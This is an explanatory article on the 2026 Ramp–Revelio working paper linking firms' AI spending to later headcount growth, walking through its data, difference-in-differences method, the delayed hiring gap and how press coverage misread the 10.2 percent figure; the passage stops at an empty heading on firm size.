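# Delayed and spending-dependent job growth in the Ramp–Revelio study of AI adoption

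## The study and how it linked AI spending to jobs

On 30 June 2026 three economists published a working paper on staff numbers at 21,559 US firms, about a quarter of which had begun paying regularly for AI tools. Firms that spent heavily on AI per employee grew faster afterwards than similar firms that had not yet started paying, and their headcount was about 10 percent higher than those firms' on average over the following two years. This extra growth emerged roughly 6 to 12 months after a firm began paying. Light spenders grew no faster than their own comparison group.

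Ara Kharazian and Ryan Stevens work for Ramp, which handles card and bill payments for businesses, and Lisa Simon is chief economist of Revelio Labs, which compiles workforce data from public online profiles. Their paper, *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026), is the first they know of to join firms' actual AI spending to workforce records at scale. Earlier researchers had mostly relied on exposure scores, which rate each occupation by how many of its tasks a language model could in principle do. Every bookkeeper in the country gets the same score, so the scores cannot distinguish firms that have bought AI from firms that have not. Ramp's payment records show which firms have bought it. Stevens had already used those records in January, in *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), to study whether firms were replacing paid labour with AI, but he had no count of each firm's employees, which Revelio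 could supply.

Kharazian (2026) summarised the findings for his newsletter readers on the day of publication, in *We can finally say AI isn’t killing jobs*, and added that he and his colleagues intend to update the results as more data comes in. News coverage followed within days, and Hale (2026) noted the delay in the headline, *New report claims companies which embrace AI also add more workers (eventually)*. By August, Fortune (2026) was citing the study as a hopeful sign among mixed evidence, alongside official figures showing that US employers had unexpectedly cut 23,000 jobs in July.

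### Ramp's business

Ramp, a New York company that started in 2019, sells corporate cards, bill payment, expense management and accounting software to companies. It had more than 70,000 customers at the start of June, according to Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan's *Ramp Raises Series F at $44 Billion Valuation* (2026). In October, Ramp reported 85,000 customers and annualised revenue above $2 billion, and raised money at a valuation of $60 billion, according to Dina's *‘More countries coming very soon’* (2026).

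Part of that growth plan concerns AI bills. AI companies charge many business customers by the token, a small unit of text that a model reads or writes, and finance departments often struggle to see who is using how much. Ramp sells software for tracking and limiting these costs. SiliconANGLE's *Ramp targets AI’s fastest-growing cost with expanded token spend tracking* (2026) reported that Ramp expanded the product on 16 July, about two weeks after the study came out. In August Ramp launched Router, a service that sends each request to the AI model with the best mix of cost and performance for the job.

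Ramp has more to sell when firms spend a lot on AI, and its economists have found that firms which spend a lot on AI do well. Ramp also markets its tracking software partly as a way to cut AI costs, so its interest isn't simply in higher spending. This commercial interest is a reason to look closely at how the economists built their numbers, though it doesn't make the estimates wrong. They describe their method in enough detail to follow.

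### Payments and profiles

Ramp holds the date, amount and merchant of each payment a customer makes through its cards or bill-payment service, and sometimes the individual lines of the invoice. Kharazian and colleagues identified the payments to AI vendors. These included subscriptions to large language models, coding agents (programs that write and change software with some independence), image and video generators and AI search tools, as well as rented graphics processors and services that run models on a customer's behalf. The researchers then added up each firm's AI spending by month.

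Revelio estimates each firm's monthly headcount from millions of public professional profiles, on which people list their employers, job titles and dates of employment. It counts the people who report working at the firm that month, and weights the profiles to correct for groups that use such sites less. The authors report that the weighted figures closely track benchmark labour statistics, though the one benchmark they name is Revelio's own series. The monthly records run from January 2021 to February 2026. The authors stopped there because people can be slow to update their profiles after changing jobs, which makes the most recent months unreliable.

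The authors matched each Ramp customer to a Revelio company with exactly the same web domain. When several Revelio companies shared a domain, the authors chose among them by similarity of name and by size. They then removed duplicates on both sides, so that each Ramp customer has at most one Revelio counterpart and vice versa.

The study includes a matched firm only if it spent at least $5,000 a month through Ramp, across all goods and services, for at least six consecutive months. A firm that uses its Ramp card only occasionally may well pay its AI vendors some other way, and Ramp's records would then wrongly show no AI use. After that, a given month counts only if the firm again spent at least $5,000 and had at least five employees by Revelio's weighted estimate.

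Because of these filters, a firm that shrinks below five people or winds down its spending drops out of the calculation for those months instead of counting as a loss of jobs. This applies to both adopters and the comparison firms, so it is hard to say which way it would bias the result, but the estimates describe firms that remained active customers.

### What counts as adopting AI

The authors date a firm's AI adoption to the first of three consecutive months in which it paid AI vendors at least $100 a month. If $AI_{i,t}$ is what firm $i$ paid AI vendors in month $t$, the adoption month $G_i$ is

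$$G_i = \min\{t : AI_{i,t} \ge 100,\; AI_{i,t+1} \ge 100,\; AI_{i,t+2} \ge 100\}$$

The study defines AI adoption so as to exclude one-off experiments, such as an employee trying a chatbot for a month on the company card, and keep purchases that look like a decision by the organisation. A firm that spends $120 in each of March, April and May counts as an adopter from March, but one that spends $2,000 on an AI image tool for a single campaign in May and nothing afterwards does not count. Once a firm has adopted, it remains classified as an adopter even if it later cancels everything.

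The $100 threshold applies to the whole firm, and it is low. In the press coverage, *Research Suggests Jobs May be Safer at Companies that Embrace AI* (Christopher, 2026) reported that the intense adopters spent more than $100 a month *per employee*, but that group actually averaged $33.67 per employee.

The number of firms that count as AI users depends heavily on the definition. Kharazian and colleagues cite Census Bureau surveys in which 17 to 20 percent of US businesses reported using AI between December 2025 and May 2026, and a survey of senior executives in four countries in which about 69 percent of firms did. Their own rule counts only sustained use that appears in Ramp's payments, so a firm whose staff rely on free chatbots would count as a never-adopter, even if they used them heavily.

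Adopters must also have started at least three months after first meeting the spending filter, so that the data include a period before adoption, and the data must cover all three months that define adoption. This excludes a start-up that was already paying for AI when it joined Ramp.

The final sample has 15,926 firms that never adopted AI and 5,633 that did. The researchers divided the adopters by AI spending per employee in the first three months, calling the top third high-intensity and the rest low-intensity. The final sample includes 1,664 high-intensity adopters and 3,969 low-intensity ones, so the finding about heavy spenders rests on fewer than 8 percent of the firms.

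### Difference-in-differences

The study uses difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period.

Alder has 40 employees when it adopts AI and 46 a year later, a rise of 15 percent, but it might have hired some of those people anyway. Birch, which doesn't buy AI until after that year, grows from 200 employees to 210 over the same period, or 5 percent. That serves as a guess at how much Alder would have grown without AI. At that rate, Alder would have reached 42 employees. The estimated effect of AI is the difference between 42 and the actual 46, or 9.5 percent.

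Subtracting raw numbers of people would have given nonsense here: Alder added 6 and Birch added 10, so AI would seem to have cost Alder 4 jobs. To avoid this the authors work with the natural logarithm of headcount, which turns equal percentage changes into equal steps whatever a firm's size:

$$(\ln 46 - \ln 40) - (\ln 210 - \ln 200) \approx 0.140 - 0.049 = 0.091$$

The result is in log points. A difference of $x$ log points is a proportional difference of $e^x - 1$, so 0.091 log points is about 0.095, or 9.5 percent. The two measures are close for small values, with 0.10 log points equal to about 10.5 percent, but the gap grows as the values rise, and 0.50 log points is about 65 percent.

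This estimate depends on Birch's growth being a good guess at how Alder would have grown without AI. The general assumption, called parallel trends, is that adopters and comparison firms would have grown alike if the adopters had not yet adopted AI. Suppose Alder had just raised money from investors and would have grown 12 percent regardless. It would have reached about 45 employees without AI, so the true effect of AI would be under 3 percent. The calculation would still give 9.5 percent, with no sign of the error. Researchers cannot prove the assumption because they cannot observe how Alder would have grown without AI. They can only check whether the two groups grew alike before adoption and whether the comparison firms are a sensible choice.

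### Why the comparison firms are later adopters

Kharazian and colleagues decided against comparing adopters with the nearly 16,000 never-adopters because adopters were already growing faster before they bought AI. The median adopter grew 6.0 percent in the year before adoption, while the median never-adopter grew 1.6 percent in the year to December 2024. Adopters were also far more likely to have venture capital backing (34.0 percent, against 9.5 percent of never-adopters) and to be in information, finance or professional services. Their headcount would therefore grow faster than that of never-adopters even if AI had no effect.

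The authors prefer to compare adopters with not-yet adopters, firms that will adopt AI later in the study period but have not done so by the month in question. These firms presumably share the traits that lead a firm to buy AI eventually. Average headcount in the two groups stayed close over the 12 months before adoption. The comparison does not explain why one firm adopted in 2023 and another in 2025, and a firm that is about to expand might well choose that moment to buy new software.

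The study also compares high-intensity adopters only with firms that later become high-intensity adopters, and low-intensity adopters only with later low-intensity ones. Otherwise, a small software start-up spending heavily on coding agents could be compared with a large retailer that has a few chatbot subscriptions. The study adjusts for sector too, so that a boom across the software industry, for example, is not mistaken for an effect of AI.

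### Firms that adopt in different months

Alder and Birch had only one adoption date between them, but the real firms adopted in many different months from late 2022 onwards. This causes a problem that economists fully understood only around 2020. The traditional approach was to run a single regression on all firms and months together, which partly uses firms that have already adopted as the comparison for firms adopting later. If the effect of AI builds up slowly, the early adopters are still growing because of it, and subtracting their growth from that of the later adopters lowers the estimate. In bad cases, this can make a real gain look like a loss. The traditional approach would have suited this study badly because the study reports a slow build-up.

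Kharazian and his co-authors instead use a method that the econometricians Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna published in 2021. It breaks the problem into many small comparisons, none of which uses a firm that has already adopted as a benchmark. The first step is to sort firms into adoption cohorts, each consisting of all the firms that adopted in the same calendar month. For each cohort $g$, calendar month $t$ and spending group $k$, the quantity of interest is

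$$ATT_k(g,t) = E\left[\,Y_{it}(g) - Y_{it}(0) \mid G_i = g,\; i \in k\,\right]$$

$Y_{it}(g)$ is the log headcount of firm $i$ in month $t$ given that it adopted AI in month $g$, and $Y_{it}(0)$ is what its log headcount would have been had it not adopted by then. ATT, the "average treatment effect on the treated", is the average effect of adoption on the firms that adopted.

The second term can't be observed, so the method estimates it much as the example did with Birch. For firms that adopted in March 2023, the December 2023 calculation starts with their change in log headcount since February 2023, the last month before adoption. It then subtracts the change over the same months among firms in the same spending group that had still not adopted by December. A firm that adopted in September 2023 is therefore no longer eligible as a comparison for December 2023, but one that adopted in June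 2025 is still eligible.

Repeating this for every cohort and month produces many separate estimates, which the study lines up by months since adoption and averages across cohorts. The result is an event study, a set of estimates of the gap between adopters and comparison firms in each month before and after adoption. These estimates show the delay in hiring. The months before adoption serve as a check on parallel trends, because a gap that opens before a firm buys any AI cannot be an effect of the purchase.

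The last firms to qualify as adopters did so in December 2025, because the study required three months of payments by February 2026. After November 2025, there are therefore no not-yet adopters left for comparison. An estimate for 24 months after adoption can only come from firms that adopted by November 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release. The event study uses nearly all adopters to estimate the early months after adoption, but only a small group of early adopters for the late months.

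The headline figures are averages over the adoption month and the 24 months after it. The estimate for high-intensity adopters is 0.097 log points, or 10.2 percent. Its standard error of 0.022 implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 15 percent. The estimate for low-intensity adopters is −0.006, with a standard error of 0.016. This is indistinguishable from zero, so it does not support Christopher's report that these firms reduced headcount.

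The 10.2 percent figure is the average headcount gap between adopters and firms that had not yet adopted AI, measured over the two years after adoption. It understates the estimated gap at the end of that period because the average includes the early months, when there was hardly any gap. It also does not measure adopters' total growth, though Kharazian's statement that firms "grow headcount 10.2%" over the two years sounds like a firm of 100 people becoming a firm of 110.

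### Firms and workers outside the sample

The study covers only Ramp customers, which excludes businesses that pay bills through a bank or a rival service. Its filters also remove very small firms and light users of Ramp. Kharazian and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably leans towards technology-minded firms and office work, and they do not claim that it represents the whole US economy.

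The headcount figures also have gaps. The research was not limited to white-collar workers, although HRD's *Companies spending most on AI are hiring faster than everyone else* described it that way. The sample includes builders, restaurants and health-care providers. But a line cook is less likely than a software engineer to keep a professional profile, and Revelio's weights can only partly make up for people without profiles. A steady shortfall would have little effect because the method compares growth rates. If profiles capture 80 percent of a firm's staff throughout, the growth rate is still correct. A change in coverage after adoption would distort it. For instance, if a firm's new hires were more likely than its existing staff to keep profiles, some of the measured growth would come from the higher share of staff with profiles rather than from added jobs.

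The study's headcounts would also mostly leave out freelancers hired by the task through online marketplaces, because they are not employees. A company could therefore drop its freelancers, add staff and appear in the study only as a case of growth. There is some evidence that AI did replace this kind of paid work. In his January paper, Stevens found that firms that had spent heavily on online freelance marketplaces later adopted AI more intensively and cut their spending on contract labour. For each dollar less they spent on freelancers, they spent about three cents more on AI.

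## Monthly employment records: when the extra hiring appeared

For each month from a year before adoption to two years after, Kharazian and colleagues estimated the headcount gap between high-intensity adopters and firms that had not yet adopted AI. Their text gives six of the post-adoption estimates, and their charts show the rest. The gap was close to zero in the adoption month and reached about 57 percent two years later.

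The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published figures. One expresses the gap as a number of employees at a firm that would otherwise have had 27, about the average for high-intensity adopters just before they adopted AI. The other gives the latest month in which a firm could have adopted AI and still count towards the estimate.

| Months since adoption | Gap (log points) | Gap (percent) | Extra staff at a firm of 27 | Latest adopters included |
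|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003 | 0.3 | 0.1 | November 2025 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 2.0 | 0.5 | August 2025 |
| 6 | 0.071 | 7.4 | 2.0 | May 2025 |
| 12 | 0.188 | 20.7 | 5.6 | November 2024 |
| 18 | 0.277 | 31.9 | 8.6 | May 2024 |
| 24 | 0.452 | 57.1 | 15.4 | November 2023 |

### A gradual rise

The authors write that "the earliest signs of growth emerge roughly 6-12 months after adoption". This is roughly right, but the estimates rise gradually rather than starting at a particular date. They rise by about 0.6 percent a month over the first three months, 1.7 percent a month over the next three, and then 1.5 to 2 percent a month until month 18. If the curve has a turning point, it comes between months 3 and 6. By month 6 the gap is already 7.4 percent, or two extra people at a firm of 27.

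The estimates measure how much faster adopters grew than the comparison firms, so a gap near zero means that the two groups grew at about the same pace. Most adopters were already growing before they bought AI, and they presumably kept hiring in the first few months too. Some accounts make the delay sound sharper. According to Ramp's *Companies hire more after AI adoption*, a letter Kharazian published with the study, firms "don't increase their headcount until 6-12 months following adoption". HRD reported that adopters typically see no headcount gains for at least six months to a year.

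The month in which a gap becomes visible also depends on how many firms are in the study. An estimate of 2 percent at month 3 is hard to distinguish from zero with 1,664 high-intensity adopters, but it might be clearly distinguishable with ten times as many. So "6-12 months" is better read as the time the gap took to become noticeable in this sample. The firms could have begun hiring a little faster well before that.

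Month 0 is also an approximate starting point. Some firms had surely used AI earlier, through free accounts or small subscriptions below the study's $100 threshold, so their real delay was longer than the measured one. However, firms decided to hire earlier than the table suggests, because recruiting takes time and employees enter the headcount only when they start work. A firm that decided in month 3 to create a job might not have filled it until month 5 or 6.

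### What the 10.2 percent average measures

The study's headline average for months 0 to 24 is 0.097 log points, or 10.2 percent. Based on straight-line interpolation between the published points, the monthly estimates pass that average between months 7 and 8. They are about twice the average by month 12 and more than four times the average by month 24.

Even as an average, 0.097 looks low at first. Drawing straight lines between the six published estimates to fill in the missing months, and weighting all 25 months equally, gives an average of about 0.19 log points, or 21 percent. The paper does not report this average, but the unpublished estimates would have to fall far from those lines to bring it down to 0.097.

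The difference comes from the weights. Kharazian and his co-authors describe their headline figure as the "simple" aggregate. In *Getting Started with the did Package*, a guide to software for the Callaway and Sant'Anna method, that is the name for an average over every combination of adoption cohort and calendar month, with larger cohorts counting for more. Grouped by months since adoption, it comes to

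$$\text{average} = \frac{\sum_{e=0}^{24} n_e \, ATT(e)}{\sum_{e=0}^{24} n_e}$$

Here $ATT(e)$ is the estimate for $e$ months after adoption, and $n_e$ is the number of adopters in the cohorts that contribute to it. Because $n_e$ is largest in the early months, when the gap was small, those months get much more weight than the late ones.

The paper doesn't report $n_e$, but with a rough guess for it, the monthly estimates are consistent with the headline figure of 0.097. If the number of firms fell in a straight line from its full value at month 0 to zero at month 24, the average would be about 0.11. A somewhat faster fall would give 0.097, which would make sense if adoption picked up over time, because many firms would then have adopted too recently to have reached the later months.

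The software guide uses simulated data to show how much the weights can matter. Three groups start a treatment one period apart, and the true effect for each is 1 in the first period, 2 in the second and 3 in the third. The data end after the earliest group's third period of treatment, when the last group has had only one. Weighting each length of treatment equally gives an average of 1.99. The simple average is 1.66, because more groups have reached the first period of treatment than the third.

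The guide recommends against the simple average in most applications for a different reason. The average gives extra weight to groups that started early, because they contribute more periods. In the Ramp data, a firm that adopted in November 2023 can count in 25 monthly estimates, while a firm that adopted in November 2025 can count in only one. The guide instead recommends averaging over time within each cohort and then across cohorts, so that each firm counts about equally. This gives 1.49 in the simulated example.

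For Ramp's customers, that version would estimate how far ahead the average heavy spender has been since it adopted. It would probably be below 10.2 percent, because recent adopters have been through only the early months, but the authors don't report it. The month-24 estimate, which measures how far ahead a heavy spender is after two years, is far higher and much less certain.

Kharazian's letter described the 10.2 percent as growth over two years, and the paper uses nearly the same words in one place. Most readers saw the figure described this way. HRD repeated the description, Hale reported a rise of around 10 percent during the first two years, and Big Technology's *Heavy AI Adoption Linked To More Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows* quoted the letter directly.

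Taken literally, growth of 10.2 percent over two years means that high-intensity adopters grew about 5 percent a year, compared with a median of 8.9 percent in the year before they adopted. Heavy AI spending would then have coincided with a slowdown, the opposite of what the study found.

Kerravala (2026), in *Data From 21,000 Firms Reveals*, was more accurate. He kept the comparison with similar firms that had not yet adopted, and noted that the gap is negligible at first and much larger by months 12 to 18. But he also gave 10.2 percent as the increase over the first 24 months, which doesn't fit a gap that had already passed 20 percent after one year.

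### Few firms in the late months

The month-24 estimate is the most striking in the table but also the least reliable. The average high-intensity adopter had only 13.4 months of data after adoption, so for most of the 1,664 firms the data ended well before month 24. The paper notes that the confidence intervals widen in the late months as fewer firms remain.

The number of comparison firms also shrinks over time, and none remain after November 2025. *Beyond Parallel Trends* (2025) notes that, in general, when more and more groups take up a treatment, the pool of groups still untreated may shrink in later periods.

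Firms that adopted in November 2023 reached month 24 in November 2025, when the only comparison firms left were those about to adopt in December. If the 1,664 high-intensity adopters had been spread evenly from late 2022 to the end of 2025, about 45 would have adopted each month. The study also adjusts for sector, and 45 is a small number of firms to divide among software, finance, manufacturing, health care and other sectors. Firms that adopted in early 2023 had more comparison firms left at month 24, but there were probably fewer of these early adopters.

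The estimates climb fastest in this stretch, from 0.277 at month 18 to 0.452 at month 24, or almost 3 percent a month. That rise deserves little weight because a few early adopters that grew very quickly, or a few late adopters that shrank, could move the final estimates a long way. The month-12 and month-18 estimates are safer evidence that the gap kept growing after the first half-year, though the month-18 estimate already excludes every firm that adopted after May 2024.

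The kind of firm in the comparison group may also change. Firms that adopted in March 2023 reached month 6 that September, when the comparison group was all the heavy spenders that adopted from October 2023 onwards. By month 24, in March 2025, only those that adopted from April 2025 onwards were left. If firms tend to buy AI when they are about to expand, the comparison group would keep losing firms just as they started to grow faster, leaving the slower ones. The measured gap would then widen even if AI had no effect on hiring. The parallel-trends assumption rules this out, but it has to hold over two years for the late estimates and only a few months for the early ones.

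### Time since adoption or a changing mix of firms

Each row of the table describes a different set of firms, as the last column shows. The figures, 2 percent ahead after three months, 7 percent after six and 21 percent after a year, therefore may not show the path of a typical firm. If the early adopters gained more than the later ones, the figures would rise partly because the later adopters drop out of the later rows.

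Suppose firms adopting in 2023 get 20 percent ahead within six months and then stay there, while an equal number of firms adopting in early 2025 get only 2 percent ahead within six months. The average lead at month 6 is 11 percent. Only the 2023 firms have reached month 18, so the average there is 20 percent. The curve rises between those months even though no firm's lead grew.

Callaway and Sant'Anna gave a more extreme example in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (2018), an early version of the article that set out their method. The effect shrinks over time in every group, but it is larger in groups that started earlier, so an average that lets groups drop out makes the effect appear to grow. *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) gives the same warning for event studies in general, that differences between lengths of exposure may reflect a change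 in which groups are in the average.

A changing mix of firms can't explain the whole curve in the Ramp study, because the method measures each firm's headcount against its own level in the month before adoption, so every cohort starts from a gap of zero. If the month-24 estimate is even roughly right, headcount at the firms behind it grew much more than at their comparison firms within two years of adoption. The published figures don't show when that gap opened or whether later adopters are on the same path.

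The table is consistent with two explanations. In the first, each cohort follows roughly the same curve, and firms that adopted in mid-2025 will be far ahead of their comparison firms in employment by mid-2027. In the second, the 2023 adopters, which started paying for AI within a year of ChatGPT's release, were unusual. They pulled far ahead and now dominate the late estimates, while firms that adopted later get a few percent ahead and stop there. Only the first explanation gives a firm deciding on its AI budget now any reason to expect a lead of 20 or 30 percent.

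The standard check for this, which Callaway and Sant'Anna proposed in the same article, is to keep only the cohorts with enough months of data after adoption and follow those same firms throughout. For a 24-month curve, that means the firms that adopted by November 2023. If these firms were about 7 percent ahead at month 6 and 21 percent ahead at month 12, as in the full sample, the rise would reflect time since adoption. If they were already 25 percent ahead at month 6, much of the later rise in the published curve would come from the changing mix of firms.

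The drawback is that a 24-month check would include only a small group of early adopters. A 12-month check would include every firm that adopted by November 2024 and still cover the period in which the authors place the first signs of growth. The shorter check seems more useful, and it should be easy to run because the usual software for the method has a setting for it.

Kharazian and his colleagues don't report either version or separate results by year of adoption, but they plan to add newer cohorts and longer follow-up periods. Once the firms that adopted in 2024 and 2025 reach month 24, researchers will be able to check directly whether their employment followed the same path as that of earlier adopters. Firms that adopt in 2026 and 2027 could then serve as comparisons for months that now have none.

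### Late updates to online profiles

The headcounts come from online profiles, and people often take a while to add a new job. This lag alone might seem enough to produce the delay, if a firm hired people straight after adopting AI and they updated their profiles half a year later.

For most of the study period this is unlikely, because people enter the month in which they started a job. Someone who joined a firm in March 2024 and updated their profile that September would appear in the analysis as an employee from March. As long as people give roughly the right dates, late updates distort only the most recent months, when many people have changed jobs but not yet updated their profiles.

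Revelio Labs' *Revelio Public Labor Statistics (RPLS) Methodology* (2025) describes two causes of delay in Revelio's data. Employees are slow to update their profiles, particularly after a layoff, and data suppliers visit each profile only from time to time. *Time Travel on Professional Profiles* (Bloom, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used monthly versions of Revelio's data and found that the median gap between two visits to a profile was 58 days. Lisa Simon co-wrote both that paper and the Ramp study.

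They also found that about one in five US users with at least 100 connections had changed the title or description of a job they had already left. These edits could make counts of engineers or salespeople in a past year less accurate, but they matter less for total headcount, which depends on where and when people worked.

The Ramp study's data cutoff was February 2026, four months before publication. Late profile updates had more time than that to appear, because the last month with comparison firms is November 2025. If the researchers collected their data shortly before publication, a typical profile would have had about three visits in the seven months after November. Some people will still not have updated their profiles, but too few records are missing to create a delay of 6 to 12 months among firms that adopted AI in 2023 or 2024.

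Any remaining distortion mostly affects the later rows of the table. The month-0 estimate draws on calendar months from late 2022 to November 2025, but the month-24 estimate uses only the last year or so of that period, when missing updates are most common. Missing hires would make fast-growing adopters look smaller than they were, so the true gap would be larger than the estimate. Missing departures would have the opposite effect. If some heavy AI spenders laid people off in the second half of 2025, the data might not yet include some of those cuts, since laid-off workers are especially slow to update their profiles.

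Late updates affect comparison firms too, and the method subtracts any effect common to both groups. But Revelio found that the delay varies by industry, company size, location and type of job. Comparing heavy spenders with other heavy spenders and adjusting for sector should remove some of that variation, but not all.

Revelio also has a statistical model for estimating job moves that people have yet to report. According to Revelio Labs' *Methodologies*, it compares older snapshots of a company's workforce with newer ones to calculate how many arrivals and departures were missing at first, then uses this to estimate how many are missing now. It also accounts for seasonal patterns, known layoffs and the company's overall hiring pattern. Kharazian and his co-authors describe Revelio's weights for under-represented workers but don't mention this correction. If their headcounts include it, the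 figures for the last few months are partly forecasts, and a firm that had been hiring quickly might appear to keep doing so for a while after it had slowed down.

Revelio revises its past figures as new profile data arrive, so the authors could test how much late updates matter by running the same analysis on a newer copy of the data, still stopping at February 2026. If the estimates for months 18 and 24 barely changed, late updates would not be a serious concern.

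## Spending records: how heavy and light adopters differed

Only the heavy spenders pulled ahead of their comparison firms, so the result depends on how the study sorted adopters into heavy and light. Kharazian and colleagues ranked them by AI spending per employee, averaged over the first three months after adoption. For firm $i$, which adopted in month $G_i$, this is

$$\text{PEPM}_i = \frac{AI_{i,G_i} + AI_{i,G_i+1} + AI_{i,G_i+2}}{3 \times HC_{i,G_i-1}}$$

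PEPM means "per employee per month". The numerator is total payments to AI vendors over three months, and $HC_{i,G_i-1}$ is headcount in the month before adoption. If Alder, the 40-person firm in the earlier example, pays $900, $1,200 and $1,500 in its first three months, its AI spending is $3,600 divided by 120 (40 employees times 3 months), or $30 per employee per month.

The researchers also tried total AI spending, AI's share of all spending and the number of AI vendors. They gave three reasons for preferring spending per employee:

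- It was closely correlated with the use of more complex products, such as coding agents and APIs (connections that let a firm's own software send requests to a model), as opposed to chat subscriptions.
- It let them classify firms soon after adoption, and they found that spending in the first three months was closely correlated with spending two years later.
- Dividing by headcount before adoption makes firms of different sizes comparable, and an adopter's later hiring can't change the denominator.

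The second reason matters most in a study of hiring. A growing firm needs more software seats, so a measure based on two years of spending would put some firms in the heavy group because they had grown. Over three months, growth has much less time to affect the grouping. However, the paper doesn't report the correlations, and Kharazian told his newsletter readers that the measure is "not necessarily the ideal way to describe great AI adoption".

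### What the heavy spenders paid

High-intensity adopters spent an average of $33.67 per employee a month on AI, and low-intensity adopters spent $2.78. Big Technology reported the first figure correctly and described AI investment across the study's firms as still quite small. Christopher's Los Angeles Times story gave a figure of more than $100, which was at least three times too high and most likely came from the $100 rule for counting a whole firm as an adopter.

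HRD described about $30 per employee as the threshold for joining the high-intensity group, but that figure is the group's average. A few very large spenders can pull an average well above what most firms pay. The paper doesn't state the cut-off. If spending per employee follows a lognormal distribution, a common pattern in which most firms spend little and a few spend a great deal, the two group averages imply a cut-off of roughly $8 or $9. This estimate is rough, but the true cut-off is probably much closer to it than to $30.

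With a cut-off that low, a firm wouldn't need advanced tools to count as a heavy spender. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* reports that in June the median Ramp customer with AI spending paid $11.38 per employee, about the price of one seat on a business chatbot plan. A firm that bought every employee a seat and nothing else would probably have been in the high-intensity group.

Ramp publishes more recent spending figures in its AI Index, a monthly series on what its customers pay for AI. The October amounts in the last three rows below come from *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026).

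| Firms | Monthly AI spending per employee |
|---|---|
| Low-intensity adopters, first three months (average) | $2.78 |
| High-intensity adopters, first three months (average) | $33.67 |
| Median firm, October 2026 | $16.32 |
| Top 10 percent, October 2026 | $801 |
| Top 1 percent, October 2026 | about $10,200 |

The study's amounts come from firms that had just started paying, at some point between late 2022 and early 2026, while the index covers all paying customers in a single month, including those that have paid for years. The figure for the top 1 percent is unstable. Ramp raised its July estimate from about $7,400 to $8,000 after more transactions came in, according to its post *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. Ramp also reported there that the price of a million tokens had fallen 41 percent from its March peak, so the same budget now buys considerably more AI.

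The study's heavy spenders look moderate by the standards of late 2026. Their average spending is about twice the October median, but only 4 percent of what the top tenth pays. The study therefore provides little evidence about firms that spend hundreds or thousands of dollars per employee.

### Headcount and entry-level jobs

The table gives each group's main results as two-year averages, relative to its own comparison firms.

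| Outcome | High-intensity adopters | Low-intensity adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Total headcount | +10.2% | −0.6% (not significant) |
| Entry-level headcount | +12.0% | −1.7% (not significant) |
| Headcount above entry level | +7.7% | +0.4% (not significant) |
| Entry-level share of staff | +1.15 points | −0.52 points |
| Share of staff who are managers or above | −1.52 points | +0.66 points |

The difference in total headcount between heavy and light spenders is 0.103 log points, with a standard error of about 0.027, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The result for light spenders does not rule out a small gain or loss, because its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −3.7 to +2.6 percent. At a firm of 193 people, the average size in that group, the upper end would be about five extra jobs.

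"Entry-level" in the study means the lowest two levels of Revelio's seven-level seniority scale, whatever the person's age. The average heavy spender had 27 employees, about 10 of them entry-level. For a firm of that size, the estimates amount to 2.7 extra employees, about 1.2 of them entry-level. Most of the extra jobs were therefore above entry level, although entry-level jobs grew faster in percentage terms.

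The evidence that the mix of staff changed is weaker than the evidence for growth. Both entry-level share estimates are just under two standard errors from zero, which barely meets the usual standard for significance. The researchers also tested 16 shares in each group, and with 32 tests, one or two would normally pass by chance. The estimates for managers are somewhat firmer, at about two and a half standard errors from zero, and fit the same pattern.

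Kharazian believes that heavy adopters want people who already use AI well and find them among recent graduates. The study can't test this because it has no data on applicants' AI skills. Another possibility is that small, young companies start with founders and experienced staff, then add junior people as they grow. Before adoption, entry-level workers made up 37 percent of staff at the average heavy spender, compared with 52 percent at the average light spender, so there was room for the share to rise.

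Revelio Labs' monthly *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) uses the same seniority levels as the Ramp study but shows a very different pattern across them. It identified adopters from job advertisements for people to integrate AI into the business. Headcount at these firms grew 27 percent more than at non-adopters, with a rise of 31 percent for senior staff and only 6 percent for junior staff. The adopters were growing faster beforehand, so the 27 percent isn't an estimate of AI's effect, but that alone doesn't explain why the growth was mostly senior.

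Firm size might explain the difference. The tracker's panel includes only firms with at least 20 new US positions in the previous four years, which would exclude some of the small companies among Ramp's heavy spenders. Ramp's light spenders are much larger, and their staff also shifted away from entry-level workers and towards managers. The rise in entry-level share may therefore have more to do with being a small, growing firm than with heavy AI use. Separate results by firm size would help settle this.

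### Job functions and sectors

Heavy spenders added staff in most kinds of work. Compared with not-yet adopters, they had 10.3 percent more people in sales, 7.8 percent more in administration, 7.3 percent more in engineering, 6.3 percent more in customer service and 5.6 percent more scientists. The estimates for marketing (5.7 percent) and finance (4.6 percent) are only marginally significant, and the estimate for operations (2.2 percent) is indistinguishable from zero. The authors found no strong link between a function's presumed exposure to AI and the change in its headcount.

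These percentages are a poor guide to which function grew most, because they understate growth more when headcounts are small. Many small firms have nobody in a given function, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added one to each count before taking logs. At a firm with 7.7 engineers, the average for heavy spenders, the reported 7.3 percent corresponds to an actual increase of 8.2 percent. At a firm with a single scientist, the reported 5.6 percent corresponds to 11 percent.

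Among the six broad sector groups, only Information, which includes many software, internet and media companies, had a statistically significant result. Its heavy spenders had 13.4 percent higher headcount, with a wide 95 percent confidence interval of about 1 to 27 percent. The estimate for professional and technical services was smaller, at about 7 percent, and not significant. Light spenders showed no significant change in any sector group.

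The estimates give some support to HRD's report that almost all the headcount gains were at technology firms, but most of the estimates for other sectors are too imprecise to show where gains were absent. Only about 600 heavy spenders were outside Information, finance and professional services, and the study divides them among three sector groups. For health, education and public services, the confidence interval runs from about −21 to +40 percent, so it is compatible with either a large loss or a large gain. The result is clearer for the group containing industry, trade and logistics, where the upper end of the interval is about 8.5 percent, but the difference from Information is not statistically significant.

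The sector estimates also look low compared with the headline figure of 10.2 percent. Firms in Information, finance and professional services make up 64 percent of the heavy spenders. If they had all gained as much as the Information firms, and the rest had gained nothing, the average gain would be about 8 percent. Information firms may count for more in the headline average if they tended to adopt early, and some of the mismatch may be chance.

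### Small firms and large firms

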